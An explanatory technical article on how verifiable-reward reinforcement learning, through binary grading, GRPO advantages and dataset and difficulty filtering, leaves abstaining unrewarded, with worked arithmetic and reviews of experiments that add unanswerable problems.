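# How training on checkable answers leaves abstention unrewarded

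## How training on checkable answers works, and when declining pays

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Developers make such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In verifiable-reward training, a program checks the final answer and the result serves as the reward. This is possible in mathematics, programming and some other subjects.

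An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or "the problem cannot be solved as stated". When a model has no good answer, an abstention is usually more useful to the reader than a made-up answer stated confidently. But training favours abstentions only if they score better than guesses, and under the scoring most developers use, they never do.

A model abstains when it lacks an answer it can rely on, however harmless the question. This differs from refusing a harmful request. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may know the recipe, but it declines because of the harm, and developers train that behaviour with other data and other rewards. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "refusing everything" to mean that a model abstains on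 every question, and its analysis does not involve harm.

### One training step

Suppose the problem is "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" and the reference answer is 24. The training program samples several complete replies from the current model. Each reply is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one problem form a group. Because sampling is random, some rollouts may reach 24, others may reach 18 through a factorisation error, and one might end with "I don't know". A grader extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with 24 and returns a reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses a very simple rule, giving 1 if the reply contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the higher-reward rollouts in the group more likely and the lower-reward ones less likely, and the program moves on to new problems.

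Real training runs grade replies in large batches. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 replies to each of 512 problems and grades all 8,192 before updating the model. It uses a checking program instead of a learned reward model (a second neural network that estimates how good a reply is) because models in training tend to find and exploit a learned reward model's errors.

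The step from rewards to updates needs a standard of comparison, since a reward of 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains another network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a reply will score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and uses the average reward of the group instead. (The original system sampled 64 rollouts per question and still scored them with a learned reward model; later systems kept the algorithm and swapped in a checking program.) For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

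A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the rollout, meaning every word or piece of a word, receives this same advantage. A positive advantage pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative one pushes it down, with a limit on how much any one update can gain by moving far.

Only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The grader in *DAPO* returns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, which produces the same advantages as returning 1 and 0.

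*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that uses the plain difference r_i − mean(r) without dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the rewards agree, so dividing by it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. (Dr. GRPO also drops a division by reply length, which had penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones.) In a group of eight replies with one correct, GRPO gives the correct reply an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct reply in a group split four and four. Dr. GRPO gives them 0.875 and 0.5. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the original formula as giving the most weight to problems that are almost decided. That is true for the single correct reply but not for the whole group, since the absolute advantages add up to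 5.3 in the lopsided group and 8 in the even one. Under Dr. GRPO they add up to 1.75 and 4, so the lopsided group has less weight relative to the even one, as intended.

### What a guess is worth

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Under a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if it is only one in a thousand. Guessing still scores higher if wrong answers and abstentions both get −1, because a guess then averages 2p − 1, which is above −1 for any p above zero.

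Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) built a general argument on this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank, so a student who wants marks writes something down. In their example, Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up, while Model B is the same except that it guesses wherever A would abstain. B gets the higher score. Their formal version holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other reply. Because the list of plausible replies is finite, at least one has some chance of being correct and therefore an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never optimal.

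The proof assumes that some reply other than an abstention earns the mark. If a problem has no determinable answer and the grader gives every reply 0, guessing and abstaining score the same.

Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize how models are evaluated. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know", and developers choose among models, data and methods by such scores. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a real pair of models that behave much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini leads by almost five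 points on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini leads by about 51 if a point is subtracted for each error. GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. When the question itself stated that errors carried no penalty, it guessed on nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction.

The argument applies more directly to verifiable-reward training than to tests, because training updates the model to increase its score, while a test score only helps decide which finished model a company prefers. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which proposes rewarding accurate statements of confidence, almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses binary correctness rewards. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the argument from tests to training, and in their training runs a binary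 reward soon reduced abstention to nearly zero.

When a model's guesses are very unlikely to be right, the binary reward pushes it towards guessing only rarely, but it never pushes the other way. Suppose that in a group of sixteen rollouts, eight abstain and eight guess, each guess with a one in a thousand chance of being right. In about 99.2% of such groups, every reply scores 0 and no update follows. In the other 0.8%, almost always exactly one guess is right. GRPO gives that guess an advantage of 3.9 and every other reply −0.26, so the eight guesses average +0.26 and the eight abstentions −0.26. Because these updates are rare, the push towards guessing may take a long run to matter.

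### Chow's threshold

The usual remedy is to score wrong answers below abstentions. Under a three-way reward a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is the error penalty. Answering now earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.8 for λ = 4 and 0.9 for λ = 9. With λ = 4, a model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of problem loses half a point on average by answering, so it would do better to abstain. Setting λ = 0 lowers the threshold to zero and restores the binary reward.

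The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rejection rule for pattern recognition, where a machine that reads characters can either name the character or reject the image. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the result that a classifier should reject an input whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. The three-way reward fits this rule. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 1 + λ less, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of error, 1 − p, is less than 1/(1 + λ). Rearranging gives the formula above.

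Kalai and colleagues start instead from a threshold t and set the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). (For t = 0.75, the 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.) They also note that a designer can create the same incentive by scoring errors 0 and abstentions t. Under GRPO the two schemes produce identical advantages, because one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other and the advantage formula removes both the shift and the scale.

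A single group shows how the threshold reaches the update. Suppose that of eight rollouts two are right, four are wrong and two abstain.

| Reply | Rollouts | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | Three-way reward (λ = 1) | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

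Under the binary reward, abstentions score the same as errors, below the group average, so the update makes abstentions less likely. Under the three-way reward, abstentions score above the average. The model got a third of its attempted answers right, which is below the threshold of one half, so the update favours abstaining over answering overall, though it still favours correct answers most.

The update compares only rewards, so p is how often the model's answers to that problem turn out right, not how confident the model is. A model can abstain on the problems it would get wrong and answer the rest only if its internal state differs between the two before it gives an answer. Chow's rule also describes an ideal decision-maker, which training by small steps may not produce. Che and colleagues prove that under some conditions such training drifts towards abstaining on everything.

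### Three ways abstention goes unrewarded

The payoff for abstaining can disappear at three stages of the pipeline: in the choice of problems, in the grading and in the update.

The training set may contain no problem on which abstention is the right reply. Developers need reference answers that a program can check, so they collect problems that have them. For *DAPO*, they also had a language model rewrite questions so that all of the roughly 17,000 problems in the resulting set have integer answers. For example, a problem whose answer has the form (a + √b)/c becomes one whose answer is a + b + c. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable for a model of any size.

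The grader may also give an abstention no more reward than a wrong answer. This binary reward applies to solvable problems as much as to unanswerable ones. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem would usually serve its user better by saying so, but the grader in *DAPO* returns −1 whether the model admits this or gives a wrong integer.

GRPO may not reinforce abstention even where abstaining would be the better reply. If all the rewards in a group are equal, as they are under a binary reward when every attempt fails, each advantage is zero and the group produces no update. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples others to fill the batch. GRPO also works only on replies the model has produced, so a reward for abstaining, however large, has no effect if the model never abstains in its rollouts.

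Fixing one stage of training does not fix the others. If a developer adds unanswerable problems but keeps a grader that accepts only numbers, "the problem cannot be solved as stated" scores the same as any wrong number. A three-way reward with λ = 1 changes little if the model solves every problem in the training set more than half the time, since answering is then the better choice on all of them. Even with suitable problems and a suitable reward, a model that starts out attempting everything may never abstain during the run, which leaves the update no abstention to reinforce.

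## Choosing the problems: datasets in which every question has an answer

Verifiable-reward training needs many thousands of problems with reference answers. Developers usually collect them from competition archives, school exams and web forums, where some entries have no answer or several, ask for a proof, or depend on a missing diagram, so they clean the collection before training. Each cleaning rule is reasonable, but together the rules discard nearly every problem for which the correct response is that the answer can't be determined.

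### From 643,374 problems to 251,122

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) document each step of such a cleaning in *BIG-MATH*. They started with 643,374 problems from public collections and ended with 251,122. Of these, 47,010 are rewritten multiple-choice questions, and the other 204,112 are in their original form.

They set three requirements for each problem. It must have a single correct answer that a program can check reliably. It must be open-ended, so that a model cannot easily guess the answer. The answer must also have a closed form, such as a number or a formula, which rules out proofs.

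The first pass dealt with each source separately. NuminaMath, the largest, supplies worked solutions but no separate list of answers. Albalak and colleagues therefore looked for the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final result, and dropped every problem whose solution did not contain exactly one box, because the grader needs a single answer to compare with a reply. They also dropped 625 competition problems that contain drawing code for a figure, assuming that a model would need to see the figure. This pass also removed near-duplicates and left 463,426 problems.

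The second pass applied the same filters to all sources.

| Filter | Problems matched | Reason for removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | A model can pick the right option without the right reasoning |
| Several parts | 87,984 | How to score a partly correct reply is an open question |
| Proof | 40,509 | Valid proofs vary, and a program cannot quickly check one in ordinary language |
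| Same meaning as another problem | 27,952 | Repeats reduce variety |
| Yes/no | 5,375 | A guess is often right |
| True/false | 949 | A guess is often right |

The filters matched 233,907 distinct problems, many of which matched more than one filter. Albalak and colleagues deliberately made the filters stricter than necessary. They also removed problems with web links, since a model might need the linked content, and most problems for which neither of two test models ever reached the listed answer.

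There is a strong case for excluding multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning preceded the lucky answer. Using open-ended questions instead reduces this noise by making lucky guesses rarer, but it doesn't make abstaining a better choice, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention under a binary reward.

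To recover some of the human-written multiple-choice questions, Albalak and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.1-405B, rewrite them as open-ended ones and judge the results. One of their published failures began as a question about how two products compare, with four options: greater, equal, less, or "cannot be determined". The rewrite allows only >, < or = as an answer, which removes the fourth option. The judging model rejected the rewrite, but only because it still looked like multiple choice. Losing the fourth option did no harm here because the right answer is "less", but if "cannot be determined" had been right, the question would have had no closed-form answer to convert to.

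### Integer answers and clear questions

*DAPO* made every answer in its training set, DAPO-Math-17K, an integer because rules for reading formulas are hard to write and sometimes misread a correct answer. Integers are almost trivial to compare. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on 750 replies to 250 problems whose answers are hard to compare. The checkers recognized only 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct replies, though they accepted at most 1.6% of the wrong ones.

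The conversion can damage a problem, though, as in the worked example in the *DAPO* appendix. The original problem asks for the smallest x on the circle x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0 and lists the answer as 11 − 2√6. The converted version adds that the answer has the form k − m√n, with k, m and n integers, and asks for k + m + n, which it gives as 19. But the circle has radius √72, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The listed answer is wrong, and the conversion hides the mistake because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19.

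The converted question also lacks a unique answer. Since 6√2 equals 3√8, 2√18 and √72, the sum could also be 22, 31 or 84. The question does not state the usual convention that n has no square factor. A reply that pointed out the ambiguity and gave no number would count as wrong. The added sentence also reveals to the model that an answer of a particular form exists.

Similar rules apply outside pure mathematics. For *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a set of 600,000 questions about images from 59 existing datasets. They excluded datasets of binary questions, had a large model score each remaining question on five criteria, and removed any question that failed any of them. Two of the criteria are that the question is not too vague and that the visible content yields a single objectively correct answer. In three of their six categories (charts and documents, science and mathematics,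 and knowledge and recognition), they also removed questions whose reference answer has several values.

This filtering had mixed results. In tests on one model, it raised the average score on spatial tasks by 1.9 points but lowered it by 1.8 on science and mathematics and by 0.6 on locating and counting objects. Sarch and colleagues kept the filter for all categories because they judged the gains larger than the losses. The unfiltered runs used the answers the questions came with, so the comparison does not show what unclear questions would contribute if their reference answer were "cannot be determined".

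### No problem left to decline

A raw collection contains several kinds of problem that could teach abstention, and the rules remove each of them:

- A problem with a lost diagram or a missing source has too little information. Big-Math drops problems with drawing code or links.
- A problem with no recorded answer may be one that nobody can answer. Big-Math requires exactly one box in a NuminaMath solution and drops any problem without an extractable answer.
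- A multiple-choice question can have "cannot be determined" as its correct option. Big-Math drops the format.
- "Can the value of x be determined from this information?" asks about answerability directly. It is a yes/no question, so it goes too.
- A problem can ask for a demonstration that the data do not fix the answer. That is a proof.
- An ambiguous question has several defensible answers. The uniqueness requirement excludes it, and *Vero* has a separate test for vagueness.

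Answers such as "no real solutions" can remain in the dataset, but they are not abstentions, because saying that an equation has no real roots solves the problem.

No problem in these sets has an abstention as its reference answer, except perhaps a few that the filters missed. *Vero* keeps multiple-choice questions, and one of its published samples lists "Cannot be determined" as a wrong option. That option may be right for a few other questions. The filters also miss some defective problems, but these come with a reference answer, so the grader rewards a model for filling in the missing information the same way the answer key does.

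### The Hallucination Tax experiment

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how training on such a set affects abstention, and how adding unanswerable problems changes that effect. They started with DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 competition problems with answers, and had OpenAI's o3-mini edit problems to make them unanswerable, creating a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). Each edit deletes a needed condition, makes a quantity vague ("more than 20" pebbles instead of 20), introduces an impossible condition, changes the question to one about something the problem never mentions, or cuts off the question.

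In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive integers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't give the starting point, the erased number could also be 37, from the integers 27 to 44. On this version, a model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model, when trained with SUM, found that many combinations fit and answered "I don't know".

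Song and colleagues trained four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, they varied only the share of training problems replaced with unanswerable ones: 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50%. In every run, including those with no unanswerable problems, each question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward was always 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem, 1 for declining an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else.

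They used Proximal Policy Optimization with one rollout per problem. Comparison within groups therefore cannot explain the results.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions in UMWP, a test of human-labelled unanswerable word problems. After training on solvable problems alone, it declined 8%, although the prompt still invited it to decline. This training reduced abstention in all four models on all three tests. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the same model declined 85%, far more than before training, so the added problems did more than prevent the drop.

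The table compares training without unanswerable problems to training in which 10% of the problems are unanswerable. The SUM test has 246 unanswerable problems that people checked, and SelfAware has 1,032 unanswerable factual questions. The last column averages accuracy over five sets of solvable problems.

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, SUM test | Declined, SelfAware | Accuracy on solvable problems |
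| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |

Some losses on individual tests were larger than the averages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and did not change on MATH-500. The largest drop was 10 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC 23, but that test has only 40 problems.

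The other proportions show how much unanswerable data a model may need. Averaged over the three tests of unanswerable questions, 1% made little difference to any model. Qwen2.5-7B declined about 80% at a share of 10% and 95% at both 30% and 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed above 80% from a share of 10% upwards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely responded to 10% but declined about 90% at 30% and 95% at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 98% at 50%. (For Llama without unanswerable problems, Song and colleagues give an average of 20% to 25% in one place and almost zero in another.)

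Accuracy fell most at 50%. It dropped from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 36% to 25% for Llama and from about 49% to 43% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. These runs also had half as many solvable problems to learn from, so excessive abstention may not be the only cause of the loss.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues) reports a related effect in models that call software tools. As reinforcement learning strengthened a model's reasoning, the model more often made up tool use when a test offered no tools or only irrelevant ones.

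### Problems that were not really unanswerable

Unanswerable problems are hard to produce in bulk. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples from o3-mini and from GPT-4o, which had edited problems to make them unanswerable. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, against 66.78% of GPT-4o's, and agreed only moderately with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

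Some failed edits leave the problem answerable. The reward is then backwards, since solving the problem earns 0 and declining it earns 1. If the 13% failure rate holds across the training data, failed edits make up about 1.3% of all training problems when 10% of the problems are edited, and 6.5% when 50% are.

Building the problems by rule can avoid this. *TreeCut* represents a word problem as a tree of conditions and removes one that the answer depends on, which guarantees that the answer cannot be determined. Such a generator offers less variety, because it cannot turn an existing olympiad problem into an unanswerable one. Its problems are still not easy to recognize as unanswerable. In the worst configurations, GPT-4o made up answers to 64% of them and o3-mini to 44%.

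### Defective questions and hard ones

Song and colleagues rewarded declining only when the question was defective. On a solvable problem, declining scored 0 however hard the problem was, so guessing was still the better choice. The reward therefore gives little support for their conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

A model may be unsure whether a question is defective, and difficulty then matters indirectly. Let q be the probability that the question is defective, judging by what the model can detect, and let p be the chance of a correct answer if the question is sound. Answering earns (1 − q)p on average and declining earns q, so declining is better when

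p < q / (1 − q)

If the model cannot detect defects, q is the share of unanswerable problems in training. Declining then has a higher expected reward than guessing when p is below about 0.01 at a share of 1%, below 0.11 at 10%, below 0.43 at 30%, and below 1 at 50%. A large share of unanswerable problems can therefore push a model to decline hard but sound ones, which may account for part of the lost accuracy. Declining is still rewarded only when the question is defective, so once the model can tell that a question is sound, q is zero and guessing again has the higher expected reward.

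The tests do not settle what the models learned. The high scores on UMWP, which o3-mini did not write, are evidence that the models did not merely learn to spot o3-mini's style of editing. SelfAware is weaker evidence. No one knows the answers to its unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model can decline them without knowing which answerable questions are beyond it. A model that declined every factual question would also score 100%, because Song and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions and left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable ones. On the solvable mathematics problems, they reported accuracy but not how often the models declined.

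### Abstain-R1: paying for the missing piece

Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measured abstention on answerable questions too, and they used a reward that asks for more than "I don't know". On an unanswerable problem, declining earns 0.3, and the model earns another 0.7 if it also names what is missing. A small language model decides whether this explanation matches a reference explanation. On a solvable problem a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining −1. (Correct formatting earns a separate point.)

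They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 written examples of answering, declining and explaining, then applied GRPO to problems from SUM, about 30% of them unanswerable. The next table gives results on their own test of roughly 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other areas. Its last three rows differ only in the reward for declining a solvable problem.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained correctly |
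| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Declining a solvable problem earns 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Declining a solvable problem earns −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Declining a solvable problem earns −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Abstention almost disappears in the run without unanswerable problems, which reproduces the main finding of Song and colleagues with a different model and algorithm. This run is also a better baseline for measuring how much the repair reduces correct answers. Zhai and colleagues stress that their final model, in the last row, answers more questions correctly than the original one. But its share of correct answers is 10.3 points lower than that of the model trained without unanswerable problems.

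Rewarding explanations discourages a model from declining everything in the same words, since doing so scores only 0.3 on each unanswerable problem. Removing this reward had a modest effect, lowering the share of unanswerable questions that the model both declined and explained correctly from 55.1% to 50.2%. Without the written examples, the share was only 8.5%. The reward's effect may be small partly because the judging model was strict. In a sample of 174 explanations on SUM problems, it rejected 94 that a stronger model, o4-mini, accepted.

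When declining a solvable problem earned 0, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. The penalty of −1 reduced this to a fifth. Under that penalty, even a model that has no chance of answering correctly and can name what is missing from the question gets a higher expected score by declining only if it is more than 50% sure that the question is defective. If it can't name what is missing, it must be more than 77% sure. The penalty also makes an honest "I don't know" score worse than a made-up answer on a problem the model recognizes as sound.

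The final model was also poor at limiting its abstentions on answerable questions to those it would have got wrong. It declined 19.9 percentage points more of the answerable questions than the model trained without unanswerable problems, and answered 10.3 points fewer correctly. If the two models were otherwise equally able, the final model could have correctly answered about half of the extra questions it declined. If it had declined questions at random, that share would have been about two thirds.

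## Filtering by difficulty: removing problems the model never solves

Some problems have a clear question and a checkable answer but are too hard for the model being trained. Developers find them by having a model attempt each problem several times and measuring the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct. A difficulty filter then removes problems whose pass rate is too low or too high. The lower limit matters for abstention because it removes problems on which "I don't know" may be the best reply the model can give.

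### Filtering before training

For Big-Math, Albalak and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Llama-3.1-8B, about 30 million in all. They also sampled five to eight solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-405B for a smaller set that had already passed other filters. They kept a problem if either model reached the reference answer at least once. They used this to check the reference answers because they could not verify hundreds of thousands by hand. They exempted four sources, including MATH and GSM8K, because the answers in those sources came in a separate field.

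Other developers filter directly by difficulty. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, had each model attempt every problem 16 times and kept the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. They describe the rest as trivial or intractable for that model. They also did not train their smaller models on graph problems, because those models solved none in 16 tries. One of their test sets contains only problems that two of the models had solved exactly once in 16 tries, so it also excludes problems those models never solved.

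Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Data Loop*, used two models to build a mathematics dataset for the OpenDataArena project. The dataset is for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, but the filter works the same way. From 3.3 million problems, they kept the 815,300 that a small model failed in all four tries. Of these, they kept the 459,600 that a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved at least once in five tries. They describe the 355,700 problems removed in this second step as unsolvable, ambiguous or too difficult. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, likewise dropped problems that strong models never solved, "as they may be impossible to solve".

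Which problems the filter removes depends on which model attempts them. Big-Math keeps a problem that the 405B model solves once and the 8B model never solves. Such a problem is sound but too hard for the 8B model, which makes it good for teaching that model to abstain. Rahman and colleagues measured the pass rate of the model they were about to train, so their filter removes such problems.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail 16 attempts in a row 44% of the time. With five attempts, even a problem the model solves 10% of the time has a 59% chance of looking unsolvable.

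### Filtering during training

A filter that runs once goes out of date as the model improves. Dynamic sampling, part of *DAPO*, repeats the test on every batch. The program keeps a group only if

0 < number of correct rollouts < G

and samples further problems until the batch is full. Groups outside this range produce no update, so leaving them in makes the effective batch smaller and each update noisier. The *DAPO* paper argues mainly from the upper end of the range, since the number of problems that the model solves every time grows during training. The same rule removes the problems it never solves.

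Dynamic sampling, the last of several changes to the system, raised the score on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, from 42% to 50%. The reproduction in *Recipe* (2025), from verl, the open-source training library that *DAPO* uses, shows a much smaller gain, from 50% to 52%. Two points is less than one problem on this test, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The extra sampling also takes more compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a small model for 1,000 steps took 528 GPU-hours with GRPO and 905 with *DAPO*. The *DAPO* paper reports little change in total training time, because the model needs fewer steps to reach the same score. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the pass rate before any rollouts, and kept problems with a prediction between 0.2 and 0.8. This took 530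 GPU-hours and reached an average accuracy of 39.4%, against 37.9% for GRPO and 39.8% for *DAPO*. However, the lower limit of 0.2 removes many problems that the model sometimes solves. At a pass rate of 10%, a group of eight answers still has a 57% chance of containing a correct one.

Filtering once before training takes little compute, but it can lower accuracy. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with dynamic sampling on five models. In the table, the first number in each pair is for dynamic sampling and the second is for filtering before training. Accuracy is averaged over six mathematics tests.

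| Model | Rollouts (millions) | Training time (hours) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.6 / 3.3 | 94 / 63 | 48.4% / 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.4 / 1.6 | 84 / 62 | 60.9% / 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.4 / 5.9 | 176 / 89 | 34.1% / 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.0 / 1.6 | 102 / 62 | 54.1% / 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.1 / 6.3 | 198 / 111 | 57.8% / 51.6% |

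The early filter probably loses accuracy because its choices go out of date. The smaller number of rollouts does not explain the loss, since another method, GRESO, used as few rollouts as the early filter but updated its choice of problems during training, and it lost at most 1.5 points against dynamic sampling. Wu and colleagues found that many problems changed from useful to useless, or the reverse, between steps 500 and 1,000. Their method therefore keeps a small chance of returning to problems on which every attempt has failed so far.

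### What a pass rate of zero can mean

Besides saving computation, filtering removes problems with wrong reference answers, which are more common among those the model never solves. If 5% of the reference answers in a collection are wrong, and the model never matches a wrong one but solves 80% of the other problems at least once, then it never solves 24% of the collection. About a fifth of these unsolved problems have a wrong reference answer, four times the share in the whole collection. But the filter also discards nearly four correctly labelled problems for each mislabelled one.

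Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that their check very likely removes some problems only because they are too hard. They also note that a wrong reference answer can pass the check if it matches a common mistake. Under a binary reward, training then reinforces that mistake, which is more harmful than the computation wasted on a wrong reference answer the model never produces.

A pass rate of zero therefore has at least four possible causes, and they call for different replies.

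| Why no attempt counts as correct | Best reply for a user | What a reward for abstaining would teach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem is too hard for the model | "I don't know" | To decline a problem it would get wrong |
| The problem has no determinable answer, although the dataset lists one | "The problem cannot be solved as stated" | To decline an unanswerable problem |
| The reference answer is wrong | The model's own answer, if it is right | To decline a problem it may be able to solve |
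| The grader cannot read a correct answer | The correct answer | To decline a problem it can solve |

In the first two cases, the filter removes a problem that could have taught abstention. In the last two, it prevents harm, and it prevents more under a three-way reward than under a binary one. If the model solves a mislabelled problem correctly every time, a binary reward gives every reply the same score, so training on that problem doesn't change the model. Under a three-way reward, each correct reply earns −λ, so a stray abstention would score higher and training would reinforce it. Tao and colleagues tested rule-based checkers and found that unreadable answers can also be common.

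The model's failed attempts can help show why it never solves a problem. If 60 of 64 attempts agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference or the grader may be wrong, although the model may also be making the same mistake each time. If the attempts give dozens of different answers, the problem is more likely to be too hard or to have no fixed answer. A correct solution from a stronger model is good evidence that the problem is sound. A developer could use this evidence to repair or remove defective problems and keep hard ones, but a filter that only counts correct attempts discards both.

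### Correctness filters and three-way rewards

Under a binary reward, dynamic sampling does not remove any training signal for abstention. A group of five wrong answers and three abstentions would produce no update even without this filtering, because all eight responses receive the same reward.

Under a three-way reward, the same group provides a training signal. GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77, whatever the size of the penalty. The update would make the model more likely to abstain on a problem it cannot solve. But the published condition in *DAPO* for keeping a group counts correct answers, and this group has none, so the program discards it.

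A filter that counts correct answers and a filter that checks whether rewards vary give different results only for groups like this one, which contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Wei and colleagues call them pro-abstention groups. When they trained with a three-way reward and ordinary GRPO, the share of abstentions rose steadily in these groups but fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one correct answer. A correctness filter would discard the pro-abstention groups and keep the groups in which abstention fell.

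The conflict arises on answerable problems that are too hard for the model. Unanswerable problems, like those of Song and colleagues, avoid it if the filter counts abstentions on them as correct, because abstention is the reference answer.

Discarding these groups can even reverse the direction of training. Suppose a model abstains on a problem 90% of the time, and its other replies are right one time in five. With λ = 1, an answer loses 0.6 points on average, so the model does best to keep abstaining. In groups of eight, the outcomes are as follows:

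- About 43% of groups contain only abstentions and carry no signal.
- About 42% mix abstentions with wrong answers and favour abstaining.
- About 15% contain at least one correct answer.

A correctness filter keeps only the last 15% of groups, each of which includes at least one lucky correct answer. As a result, about 65% of the attempted answers in these groups are right, although the model's true accuracy is 20%. Because 65% is above the threshold of one half, the updates favour answering over abstaining.

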